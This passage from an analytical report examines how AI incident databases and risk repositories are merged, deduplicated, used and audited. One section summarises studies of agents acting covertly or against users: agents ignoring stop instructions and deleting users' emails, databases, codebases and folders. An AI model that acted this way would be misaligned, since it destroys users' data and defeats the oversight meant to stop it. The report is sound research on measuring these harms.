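The number of entries rose almost tenfold, while individual cases rose from one to three. The topic attracts a lot of commentary, so composite stories are probably less common among, for example, robot accidents. Still, a plot of the raw entries would mostly show how much journalists wrote about the subject. Checking is also laborious because the website lets users download only 100 results at a time.

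### AIAAIC's wider scope

A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is curated by hand and covers controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in the collection as of September 2024, and note that it emphasises broad effects such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing.

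Some entries involve no malfunction or misuse of an AI system. Agarwal and Nene object to one about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and another about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, arguing that no AI application caused the harm. The objection is reasonable for someone studying software failures. But a curator could also defend including these entries, because the OECD's definition of an incident includes harm from the *development* of AI systems, and a data centre that trains models is arguably part of that development.

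Records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database are hard to combine because they have different fields. AIAAIC records the country, sector, technology and purpose of the system, which the AI Incident Database's basic record leaves out. The AI Incident Database names the harmed parties, but Agarwal and Nene found no field for them in AIAAIC. Two records of the same event may therefore share little besides a title, a date, the companies involved and perhaps a link to the same article.

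### Merging the three databases

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues published a merged dataset of all three collections, built in five main steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or the web address of an article.
2. For each OECD event that matched nothing in the other two databases, a language model read the summary. It kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. Spyware, ordinary malware and general IT failures did not qualify.
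3. Software formed clusters of records dated within 45 days of one another whose titles and summaries used similar words.
4. The model divided each cluster into incidents, treating later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident.
5. The model compared likely duplicates among the hand-curated records, and groups from different clusters that might belong together. Whenever it judged a pair to be the same, it judged the pair twice more without seeing its first answer, and the majority decided.

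The third step used a similarity threshold of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This did little harm because passing the threshold only made two records candidates for the model to examine. In the AI Model Risk Catalog, where software deleted one of every pair that passed its tests, such a low threshold would have removed many entries that weren't duplicates.

Repeating the comparison in the fifth step guards against wrong merges. Suppose the model mistakes two different incidents for the same one 10% of the time. If its errors were independent, only 1.9% of such pairs would still be merged after the vote. If the model also missed 10% of true duplicates, the share missed would rise only slightly, to 10.9%. The real benefit is probably smaller, since a model that misreads a summary once is likely to misread it again.

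The model's instructions were to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, so the total is probably somewhat too high. Allmendinger and colleagues checked the model's labels against a person's but report no similar test of how it grouped records, so the size of the overcount is unknown.

An invented car crash shows where duplicates could remain:

| Article | OECD's four-day window | Merger's 45-day window |
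|---|---|---|
| Day 1: the crash | First event | First incident |
| Day 3: police name the victim | Same event | Same incident |
| Day 30: the maker recalls the car | Probably a second event | Can join the first incident |
| Day 200: the victim's family sues | Probably a third event | May become a second incident |

The merger's rules assign the lawsuit to the original crash, but the model can apply them only if the two records have been paired. By day 200 the date no longer pairs them, so a match would depend on a shared link or one of the later comparisons.

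The result was 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 2,872 come from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 (68%) come only from the OECD monitor. The monitor had listed 14,530 incidents and hazards a few months earlier, so fewer than half of its entries were added as new incidents. The rest were hazards, failed the screening, or duplicated another record.

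The model screened the OECD events for actual harm but not the hand-curated records, so the 9,001 incidents did not all pass the same test. For example, one record from the AI Incident Database concerns a study in which speech-recognition systems from five companies misheard 35% of words from Black speakers and 19% from white speakers. This research finding is good evidence of unequal performance, but the database's current guidance would probably classify it as an issue rather than an incident. A consistent set of harmful events would require running the same screening on the 2,872 curated incidents.

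Another weakness is that only 4,276 of the incidents have a date for when the harm began. For the others, Allmendinger and colleagues used the date listed in a database, which can be much later.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* used the same three databases without removing the duplicates between them. Its dataset had 9,705 entries, 7,027 of them from the OECD, and one incident could appear three times. The duplicates would be a serious flaw in a count of incidents, but they matter less here because the study examines how organisations respond to incidents and reports results for each database separately. The response types it added to MIT's taxonomy make up 37% of labels in each of the two hand-curated databases and 42% in the OECD's, so removing duplicates would probably not change the conclusion that such responses are common.

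### Merging posts about misbehaving agents

Social media posts are harder to merge than news articles because they are short, often lack context and may repeat a story without linking to it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for screenshots and transcripts of "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. They also included related behaviour, such as an agent that openly ignored an instruction to stop. A language model judged 895 posts to contain credible evidence, and the team merged these in three stages:

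| Stage | Method | Groups remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group posts whose summaries use similar words | 809 |
| 2 | Merge groups that mention the same product and type of action within 60 days, if their wording is at least slightly similar | 690 |
| 3 | Review every group of three or more posts, then split or merge where needed | 698 |

Merging posts about the same story was essential because 112 of the 895 posts were about one agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails.

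The second stage also created false matches through chains. If a December post matches one from January, and the January post matches one from March, all three are grouped together even though the first and last are more than 60 days apart. The software combined six unrelated cases this way. In each, Anthropic's Claude had deleted data, such as a mobile app's directory, a database or a Downloads folder. The third-stage review separated them.

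The review probably split another group, about the coding tool Replit, into too many incidents when it turned one into five. By the study's own descriptions, two of the five posts are about the same deleted database, two are about the same erased codebase, and one is a round-up of several agents' mistakes, so the group should count as two incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) dates what appears to be the same database deletion to July 2025, three months before the study period began.

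The three extra incidents, out of 698, don't affect the main finding that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, but they show that a review can introduce errors as well as remove them. This review covered only groups of three or more posts, so it would have missed a wrong merge of two posts. The study's software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 under "manual review", which suggests that a model did at least some of the reviewing.

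The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of failures and security weaknesses in AI agents, relied more on people. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidates from 17 types of source, and software proposed links between them based on shared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles. A curator reviewed every proposed link, which reduced the list to 487 records. They publish each merge decision so that users can reverse any they disagree with. Manual review is practical for 602 candidates but would be a very large job for the OECD's 14,530.

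### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Once researchers know which incidents two databases share, they can try to estimate how many both have missed. Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. In general:

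N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of items on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose database A has 2,000 incidents, database B has 3,000, and 600 are in both. A fifth of B's incidents are also in A, so A's 2,000 incidents should be about a fifth of the total, and N is 10,000. The two databases have 4,400 different incidents between them, so they are missing 5,600.

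The formula assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Incident databases violate this assumption because they depend on much the same press. Suppose there really are 10,000 incidents, of which 2,000 receive wide news coverage and 8,000 receive little or none:

| | Wide coverage | Little or no coverage | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
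| In database A | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| In database B | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| In both | 1,440 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Estimate from the formula | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

The databases are the same sizes as before, but they now share 1,500 incidents because both include most of the famous ones. The formula gives 4,000 for the full lists, less than half the true number. It works for each group separately, because within each group the databases record incidents independently. A researcher could therefore improve a real estimate by dividing incidents by language, country or amount of coverage, though the estimate would still leave out incidents that neither database could have recorded.

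Deduplication errors usually push the estimate up. If the researchers in this example failed to match 300 of the 1,500 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 4,000 to 5,000. Composite stories would also raise it, by making one list longer without adding any matches. These errors might partly offset the effect of shared sources, but not reliably.

The published totals allow a very rough estimate. The AI Incident Database has about 1,600 incidents and AIAAIC lists more than 2,200. After the merger, they had 2,872 between them. If all of AIAAIC's entries were included, the two databases share about 930 incidents and the formula gives a total of 3,800. That is too low, since the merged dataset already contains 9,001. But if only 1,500 of AIAAIC's entries qualified, because others were issues or dated from before 2016, the overlap would be about 230 and the estimate would be 10,500. Because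 the result depends almost entirely on the overlap, a serious estimate would need to count the matches in the merged records.

A second list is more informative if it does not come from the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X. Some of the missing incidents would not have qualified because they caused no real harm. Others were harmful but too technical or too minor for a newspaper, such as an agent that deleted years of a user's files. Kumar and colleagues drew partly on existing incident databases, so overlap with those databases would reveal little about what they had all missed. They warn that duplicates in their own sources can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

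For some harms, data on how people use AI can replace a second list of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's figures that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had three individual cases. The estimate is uncertain because it extends OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and uses error rates that OpenAI measured on deliberately challenging conversations, which may be higher than in ordinary use. As far as anyone knows, most of these conversations did not end in physical harm. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, news reports would still be missing nearly all of the conversations.

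### Which incidents the databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles that an incident must clear before it enters a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as in scope. If 70% of the incidents that reached each hurdle cleared it, only 12% would clear all six.

Some incidents are much more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot that produces a shocking answer in English may be in the news within hours. In contrast, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No individual can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the problem.

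Language affects every collection, though its effect is hard to measure. The OECD monitor's search page offers four languages: Arabic, English, French and German. Its coverage is probably wider, since an incident about Meta's advertising in the merged dataset includes an article in Greek. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and did not record the language of their sources or the country where each event took place, so they can't say which regions their registry neglects. Collecting more articles in other languages would only partly solve the problem, because models may process them less accurately. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* checked the responses that a model had extracted from 100 articles and found that the errors were concentrated in the non-English articles.

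Large English-speaking companies are over-represented in the databases, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents they matched to companies' securities filings. These five companies have enormous numbers of users, so some of the concentration is real, but the 76% figure doesn't show how much. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any of the five except Alphabet.

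Deliberate misuse is the largest category in the merged dataset, with 3,828 incidents (43%), but the records for 1,706 of these name no provider or deployer. A typical news story about a deepfake scam describes the victim and the money lost but not the software that made the video. Rankings of companies by number of incidents therefore omit much of this category.

Companies' own reports do little to fill these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents, or 1.7%. This figure covers only securities filings, so it would miss an apology in a blog post, and companies only have to tell investors about risks that matter financially. Mandatory reports to regulators could eventually provide a list that doesn't depend on the press. At present they would be of little use to outsiders, since Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's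 AI Act doesn't require authorities to publish the reports they receive.

More disclosure can also distort the data. The largest source in the Agent Incident Registry, an independent security researcher's website, supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. All 75 were demonstrations or weaknesses that had not harmed anyone. Leaving them out raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Companies that readily disclose their security flaws also appear more often than companies that keep quiet. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their counts reflect who publishes, and that nobody should use them to estimate how often agents fail or to rank the companies that make agents.

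## How policymakers and companies use the entries

Many people who use a repository don't need to know how often AI causes harm. A product team checking what it has forgotten can work from a long list, whereas an insurer setting a premium needs to know how often losses happen and what they cost. The errors that matter depend on the use:

| Use | Errors that matter most | Examples in practice |
|---|---|---|
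| Checklist against omissions | Missing risks or incidents | Company control frameworks, product risk assessments |
| Shared vocabulary | Inconsistent labels | Studies of laws, incidents and company documents |
| Ranking of priorities | Overlapping or uneven categories | A survey of 272 experts |
| Measure of frequency | Duplicates, gaps and changes in reporting | Claims that AI harm is accelerating |
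| Input to pricing or law | All of the above, plus missing data on losses and exposure | No clear example |

Most evidence of use comes from the people who compile the entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page reports more than 360 citations, 370,000 website users, and talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Initiative also says governments use its work to inform risk assessments, but it doesn't name a law, regulation or government decision that drew on it. The citations and talks show that people found the work useful as background and that regulators were interested, but not that an entry changed a decision.

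### Checklists and past cases

The clearest company example is Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk. Its Harmonized Controls Framework connects more than 100 regulations with over 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. Ian Eisenberg, the company's head of AI, says the MIT repository provided "a structured starting point" for its list of risks. The repository had about 1,600 entries at the time, so Credo AI's staff presumably merged or dropped most of them. Duplicate entries do little harm in this kind of work, but if the repository omits a risk, the company's list could easily omit it too.

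Slattery and colleagues sensibly recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. They also suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. This second use is riskier, because a checklist only keeps reviewers from forgetting a subject. A company could test a diagnostic tool on scans from one hospital, mark lack of capability or robustness (7.3) as addressed, and never learn that the tool fails on scans from another hospital's scanner.

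Incident databases have a role in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that sign up to Commitment 9 monitor incident databases, media reports and research papers for serious incidents, which they must report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

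A false alarm in a database does these companies little harm, since they can investigate their own models. Gaps and delays are more harmful, because a company can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard of, and the AI Incident Database sometimes adds events years after they happened.

Past incidents can also inform the design of new products. For instance, a hospital that reads about an AI medical scribe inventing a patient's drug use can add a check for that error. *RiskLens* (2026) presents a system that compares a description of a planned product with descriptions of past incidents, then recommends cases for the product's risk assessment. Earlier researchers did similar work by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* cites studies that used the AI Incident Database to inform ethical risk assessments in healthcare, cybersecurity and automated hiring.

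### A shared vocabulary, mostly among researchers

The MIT team and CSET use the entries to map AI laws. By April 2026 they had covered more than 1,000 documents, which they also sorted by sector, actor and stage of development. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil society groups, maps incidents to MIT's categories, according to Madhu Srikumar, its head of AI safety governance. Srikumar and Eisenberg both co-authored an MIT survey of experts, so they are not complete outsiders, but each describes a specific use.

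A common vocabulary lets people compare what laws cover with what companies disclose or journalists report. These comparisons can still work if some entries are missing, but they fail if coders use a category differently in each dataset.

It is much harder to show that official documents have adopted MIT's vocabulary. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, studied whether safety benchmarks can identify systemic risks, using the Code of Practice's own categories of these risks, such as cyber offence. Golpayegani and colleagues built a vocabulary for complying with the AI Act from the Act itself and from international standards. They include MIT's taxonomy in their review of earlier work but note that it is a spreadsheet, without the formal structure that lets software exchange risk information. The full set of European standards for complying with the Act is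 overdue, so it is too early to know which sources the standards will draw on.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people who develop standards, describes the MIT repository as the work it most closely resembles, but this doesn't show that it used the repository. In NIST's case, the influence runs from the agency to MIT, since NIST guidance supplied about a quarter of the entries in MIT's first mitigation database.

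The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the OECD monitor and the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, among references mostly about deepfakes and sexual extortion. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts the report among the works that cite its repository. The Initiative's examples also include an outside comparison of AI developers' safety frameworks, which drew on the Initiative's work, but no framework that a developer based on the repository.

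### From shares of entries to regulation

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the causal labels to design interventions. Training requirements would address the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions, and technical standards would address the 42% attributed to AI systems. (Elsewhere in the paper the first figure is 38%, a difference too small to matter.)

These percentages are shares of entries, and shares of harm could be completely different. The table keeps the entries fixed and changes only how much harm the average entry of each kind represents:

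| Assumption | Harm from humans | Harm from AI | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries equally harmful | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Human-caused entries five times as harmful as the rest | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| AI-caused entries five times as harmful as the rest | 14% | 78% | 8% |

Without ratings of likelihood or severity, the repository can't show which row is closest to the truth, and repeated entries distort even the first.

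The choice of row can change which policy is better. Suppose that training would prevent 10% of human-caused harm and technical standards would prevent 20% of AI-caused harm. Based on the first row, standards would prevent 8.4% of all harm and training would prevent 3.7%. Based on the second, standards would prevent 3.4% and training would prevent 7.5%.

The suggestion also assumes that the cause of a risk determines the remedy. Training may help an employee who misreads a tool's output, but the most common combination of causes in the repository is intentional harm by a human after deployment. Training is unlikely to stop a fraudster, and a technical standard that made models refuse to help with scams might do more. Conversely, AI generated the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion, but a lawyer trained to check citations might have caught them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge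 that many "AI risks" require human intervention.

The suggestion is only one sentence in a list of possible uses, and nobody proposes dividing a budget in the ratio 37 to 42. When discussing the timing of risks, the team also states that the appropriate distribution would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which the review doesn't provide. The review supports a more modest conclusion. The frameworks describe many risks of both kinds, so a regulator who relies only on technical standards should ask what those standards leave out.

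Such figures are easiest to defend as a measure of which risks authors pay attention to. For example, 62% of the coded risks arise after deployment and only 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues worry that too much focus on deployed systems could hide dangers that arise during development. The percentages can't show that the focus is excessive, but they could prompt a research funder to ask who is studying the earlier stage. Copying between frameworks also matters less for this purpose, because an author who borrows a category is still giving it some attention.

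A repository that shows which risks get the most attention can miss the ones experts consider most serious. In *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024), project lead Peter Slattery was surprised that only 12% of frameworks mentioned competitive dynamics, the risk that developers or states cut corners in a race to build AI. A year later, experts put this risk among the most severe on the list.

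### Which risks 272 experts consider most severe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries for the estimates of probability and severity that the repository lacks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

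Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

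These five risks had the highest average severity. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Risk | Severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no further measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (17% to 26%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12% to 22%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15% to 28%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12% to 25%) | 11% |
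| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (9% to 18%) | 5% to 10% |

The order within this group means very little, since the severity scores differ by at most 0.05. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes without further measures. With pragmatic measures, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and three of the risks in the table.

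"Catastrophic" covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the global collapse of democracy. A 12% chance of catastrophic environmental harm could therefore mostly reflect the chance of huge financial losses. Forecasters in tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The 10% threshold is only a reference level that Saeri and colleagues chose for comparing risks, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

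The survey didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of the 18 risks will cause a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues caution against inferring from the separate estimates that this probability is high. It depends on how the risks are related. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But if the same event caused every catastrophe, the chance could be as low as the largest single estimate, about 22%.

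The ranking uses the repository's categories, so experts could not rate a risk that the repository omits. Some categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Others are very broad, and a broad category tends to get a higher probability because it covers more ways for things to go wrong. If the survey had separated autonomous weapons from cyberattacks, both might have ranked lower than the combined category did. The severity scale also didn't cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the team left AI welfare out of its main results.

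The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. Some volunteered, which may have favoured people who were already worried. Earlier research also found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The wording of the question also affected the rankings. The risk of overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

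The survey is still a much better guide to priorities than the number of entries, because its questions covered the quantities that matter for setting priorities. It is best used to identify which groups of risks specialists worry about most, and its exact ranks and percentages deserve little weight.

### What large companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues compared these rankings with what the world's largest listed companies disclose in public documents. They examined the 100 largest companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. Among the top 100, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 AI risks, and an estimated 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none.

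Companies most often acknowledged discrimination (41% of the top 100), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%) and fraud and scams (29%). Only 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged power centralisation or competitive dynamics. The rank correlation between experts' severity ratings and how often companies acknowledged each risk was −0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The comparison covers few risks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.54 to 0.28) and a moderate relationship is still possible.

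Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. The probability rose by about 7 percentage points for each point on the five-point vulnerability scale. Even so, companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

A gap between experts' concerns and companies' disclosures can be reasonable. A restaurant chain has little reason to tell investors that AI may concentrate power, and a company can manage a risk well without mentioning it in public. Omissions are harder to excuse in companies that develop general-purpose AI. Of the 13 such companies in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals in conflict with human ones. These counts may understate what developers disclose, because the study excluded model cards,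 where developers often discuss a model's behaviour. It also excluded unlisted companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Frequency, insurance and law

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) uses incident counts as evidence of "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". It cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which takes its counts from the AI Incident Database and recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these figures severe underestimates and interprets the rise as a sign that AI deployment is outpacing safety checks.

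The published counts are probably far too low, which makes the trend less certain. If the database captured 1% of incidents in 2023 and 2% in 2025, the true number would have risen 21%, from 14,900 to 18,100, while the published counts rose 143%.

Incident counts are easier to interpret alongside measures of how much people use AI, but those measures can be hard to find. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database and noted that no regulator counts incidents per unit of deployment. As a substitute for a measure of use, they counted the stars on eight projects on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. Stars are roughly like bookmarks, so they may track developers' interest but will miss most people who make deepfakes with a commercial app.

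Insurers also need to know how many companies use a system, which the entries don't show. Suppose a database contains 20 cases in a year in which a customer-service chatbot cost a company money, with an average loss of $100,000. The expected loss per company is $1,000 if 2,000 companies use such chatbots, but only $10 if 200,000 do. An insurer that guesses that number wrongly could set its premium a hundred times too high or too low.

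In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that most insurance for AI agents is currently "silent coverage", meaning that existing policies cover the risk without mentioning or pricing it. The team includes staff from the insurers Generali and QBE, and Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database. They give no sign that existing repositories are ready for use in underwriting, and they recommend that insurers build a shared database that combines public incidents with policyholders' private data.

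Even that database would have limits, because AI agents improve so quickly that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues therefore propose that insurers also base prices on how well a system performs in tests. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers wouldn't see this risk in a count of past incidents.

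Legal uses are equally undeveloped. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the 1,725 entries could clarify vague legal terms such as "high-risk AI systems". But under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on Article 6 and on annexes that list product laws and uses of AI. An entry about false information can apply to systems inside or outside that category, so matching a system to an entry doesn't settle its legal status. The entries may help a company identify risks once it knows which rules apply. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants not to present its data as legal, safety or investment advice.

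### From a named risk to a test result

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that almost all risk taxonomies "stop at the catalog". In an audit, they say, naming a risk is easier than choosing a test, running it on a real system and deciding how bad the result is. Their company, Eticas, sells such audits and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the paper supports it with a worked example.

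The example concerns leaks of personal information and uses published results from tests that put someone's email address in the input of a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when it was given no example of such a disclosure, 51% when given one and 84% when given three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity score and bases the grade on the worst score, which gives an E, the lowest grade. The average rate, 45%, would have hidden how quickly leaks increased as examples were added.

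This measurement is much more useful to a buyer than the label "privacy risk", but it still involves judgement. Eticas chose the 60% threshold for its highest severity score, and it keeps the thresholds for most of its other tests private. The results also don't measure how often ordinary users would cause a leak, so they are not an estimate of harm.

The MIT team has, in effect, replied to this in the company study, where Saeri and colleagues argue that AI risk reporting first needs a shared account of which risks exist, then evidence about which matter most and for whom. They point to climate reporting, which began with inconsistent voluntary disclosures, then moved to a common framework and later to legal requirements. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Slattery said at the repository's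 launch that it would need some modification before most audiences could use it.

Eticas's work partly supports this reply, because it links its test for leaks to MIT's privacy category and to six other frameworks. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the link to MIT an exact match, although MIT's category also covers information that a model correctly infers about someone. A model could pass the test and still infer a user's health condition from their questions.

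The comparison with climate reporting has a similar weakness, because companies can report emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide but AI risks have no common unit. If one company reported the number of customer complaints under MIT's privacy category and another reported how often its system disclosed personal data in a test, an investor couldn't tell which company protects personal data better.

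## How an independent audit could be done

Published tests of AI risk repositories each cover one or two steps of assembling them, most often labelling. In a full audit, outsiders would repeat every step on a sample and report how often they reached a different result. Medical researchers already do this with systematic reviews, which gather the research on a question under rules set in advance. The MIT AI Risk Repository is also a systematic review, so its auditors could use many of the same methods.

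A team of three could audit the MIT repository in eight steps. Incident databases need a different version of each:

| Step | Document repository | Incident database |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace entries | Compare a random sample with the cited pages | Compare a sample with archived copies of the articles, since outlets edit and delete them |
| 2. Extract again | Two outsiders list the risks in a sample of documents | Two outsiders fill in the date, deployer and harm from the original reports |
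| 3. Test recall | Look up relevant documents chosen beforehand | Look up events from courts and regulators |
| 4. Label again | Two outsiders label entries without seeing the existing labels | The same, with "unclear" as an option |
| 5. Find duplicates | Search for pairs that describe the same risk | Search for pairs that describe the same event, using dates and companies as well as wording |
| 6. Measure overlap | Check how far the documents share categories | Check how many incidents depend on the same outlet or news agency |
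| 7. Recalculate | Give each document, then each lineage, equal weight | Count each event once, then each campaign or faulty system once |
| 8. Check the change log | Compare two versions row by row | Also check merged records and changes of labelling model |

A lineage is a group of documents that borrow from one another, such as DeepMind's three taxonomies.

### Scoring the published methods

Before opening the database, auditors can spend a day or two reading the team's account of its work. *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, by Page and co-authors, provides a 27-item checklist of what a review should report. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the report should be detailed enough for others to replicate or update the review. The MIT paper includes a PRISMA flow diagram, but a clear description of a method doesn't show that the method is sound.

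AMSTAR 2, a checklist by Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), asks how well the team did the work. If the authors don't report a step, assessors answer "No". Many of its 16 items are about clinical evidence, but six fit the MIT repository:

| AMSTAR 2 item | MIT repository |
|---|---|
| Methods set in advance, changes justified | Yes. The team registered a protocol and disclosed two later criteria |
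| Comprehensive search | Partly. It covered several databases, but only in English |
| Two people select the documents | Partly. Two screened abstracts, but one read most of the full texts |
| Two people extract the data | No |
| Exclusions listed and justified | Partly. The paper gives general types of reason |
| Funding and conflicts reported | Yes. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving paid for the work, and two authors work for a company that evaluates AI risks |

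This result is respectable by medical standards. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* found that 137 of 220 published meta-analyses had more than one critical flaw under AMSTAR 2.

Two auditors should score the methods separately, because checklists leave room for judgement. *ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for judging whether a review's methods could have biased its results. Users assess the selection rules, search, data collection and synthesis, then make an overall judgement. When two people piloted it on eight reviews, they agreed on 26 of 40 ratings. Most disagreements arose because one of them chose "unclear".

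### How many entries to trace

Slattery and colleagues recorded page numbers, so an auditor can open each source to that page and check whether the entry's wording matches, whether the extractor dropped a qualifier, and whether the source presents the item as a risk.

The number of entries to check depends on the expected error rate p and the acceptable margin d. For 95% confidence, the formula is:

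n₀ = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, n₀ is about 456. A database of N entries needs somewhat fewer, because the sample covers a noticeable part of it:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

| Database | Entries | Entries to check |
|---|---|---|
| MIT risks | 1,725 | 361 |
| MIT mitigations, 2026 version | 2,206 | 378 |
| AI Model Risk Catalog | 2,863 | 394 |
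| Merged incident dataset of November 2026 | 9,001 | 434 |

The merged incident dataset is five times the size of the MIT repository, but an audit would need to check only a fifth more entries. If MIT's true error rate were 20%, checking the same 361 entries would still give an estimate within about 3.7 percentage points.

A sensible team would start by checking 100 entries. If the team found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or roughly 50 wrong entries in the repository, but few uses require greater accuracy than that. If it found five, the true rate could be between 2% and 11%, and it would be worth checking the other 261.

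A random sample is little help with rare categories. The repository probably has three entries on AI welfare, and a sample of 361 entries would miss all three about half the time. Auditors should therefore read every entry in the smallest subdomains and report those results separately.

Auditors also need a "can't tell" verdict for cases that nobody can settle. *Accelerating evidence synthesis for safety assessment through ClinicalTrials.gov platform* reports extraction errors in 1,497 of 7,605 trial entries from published reviews. The researchers could not correct 457 of them because the original reviewers had not clearly defined the outcome. Many sources in the MIT repository are vaguer than a clinical trial, so this verdict could be common.

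### Repeating the extraction and the labelling

Tracing can't reveal risks that the extractor skipped. To find them, two outsiders would each list every risk in about 12 documents without looking at MIT's rows. Half the documents should be numbered lists and half continuous prose.

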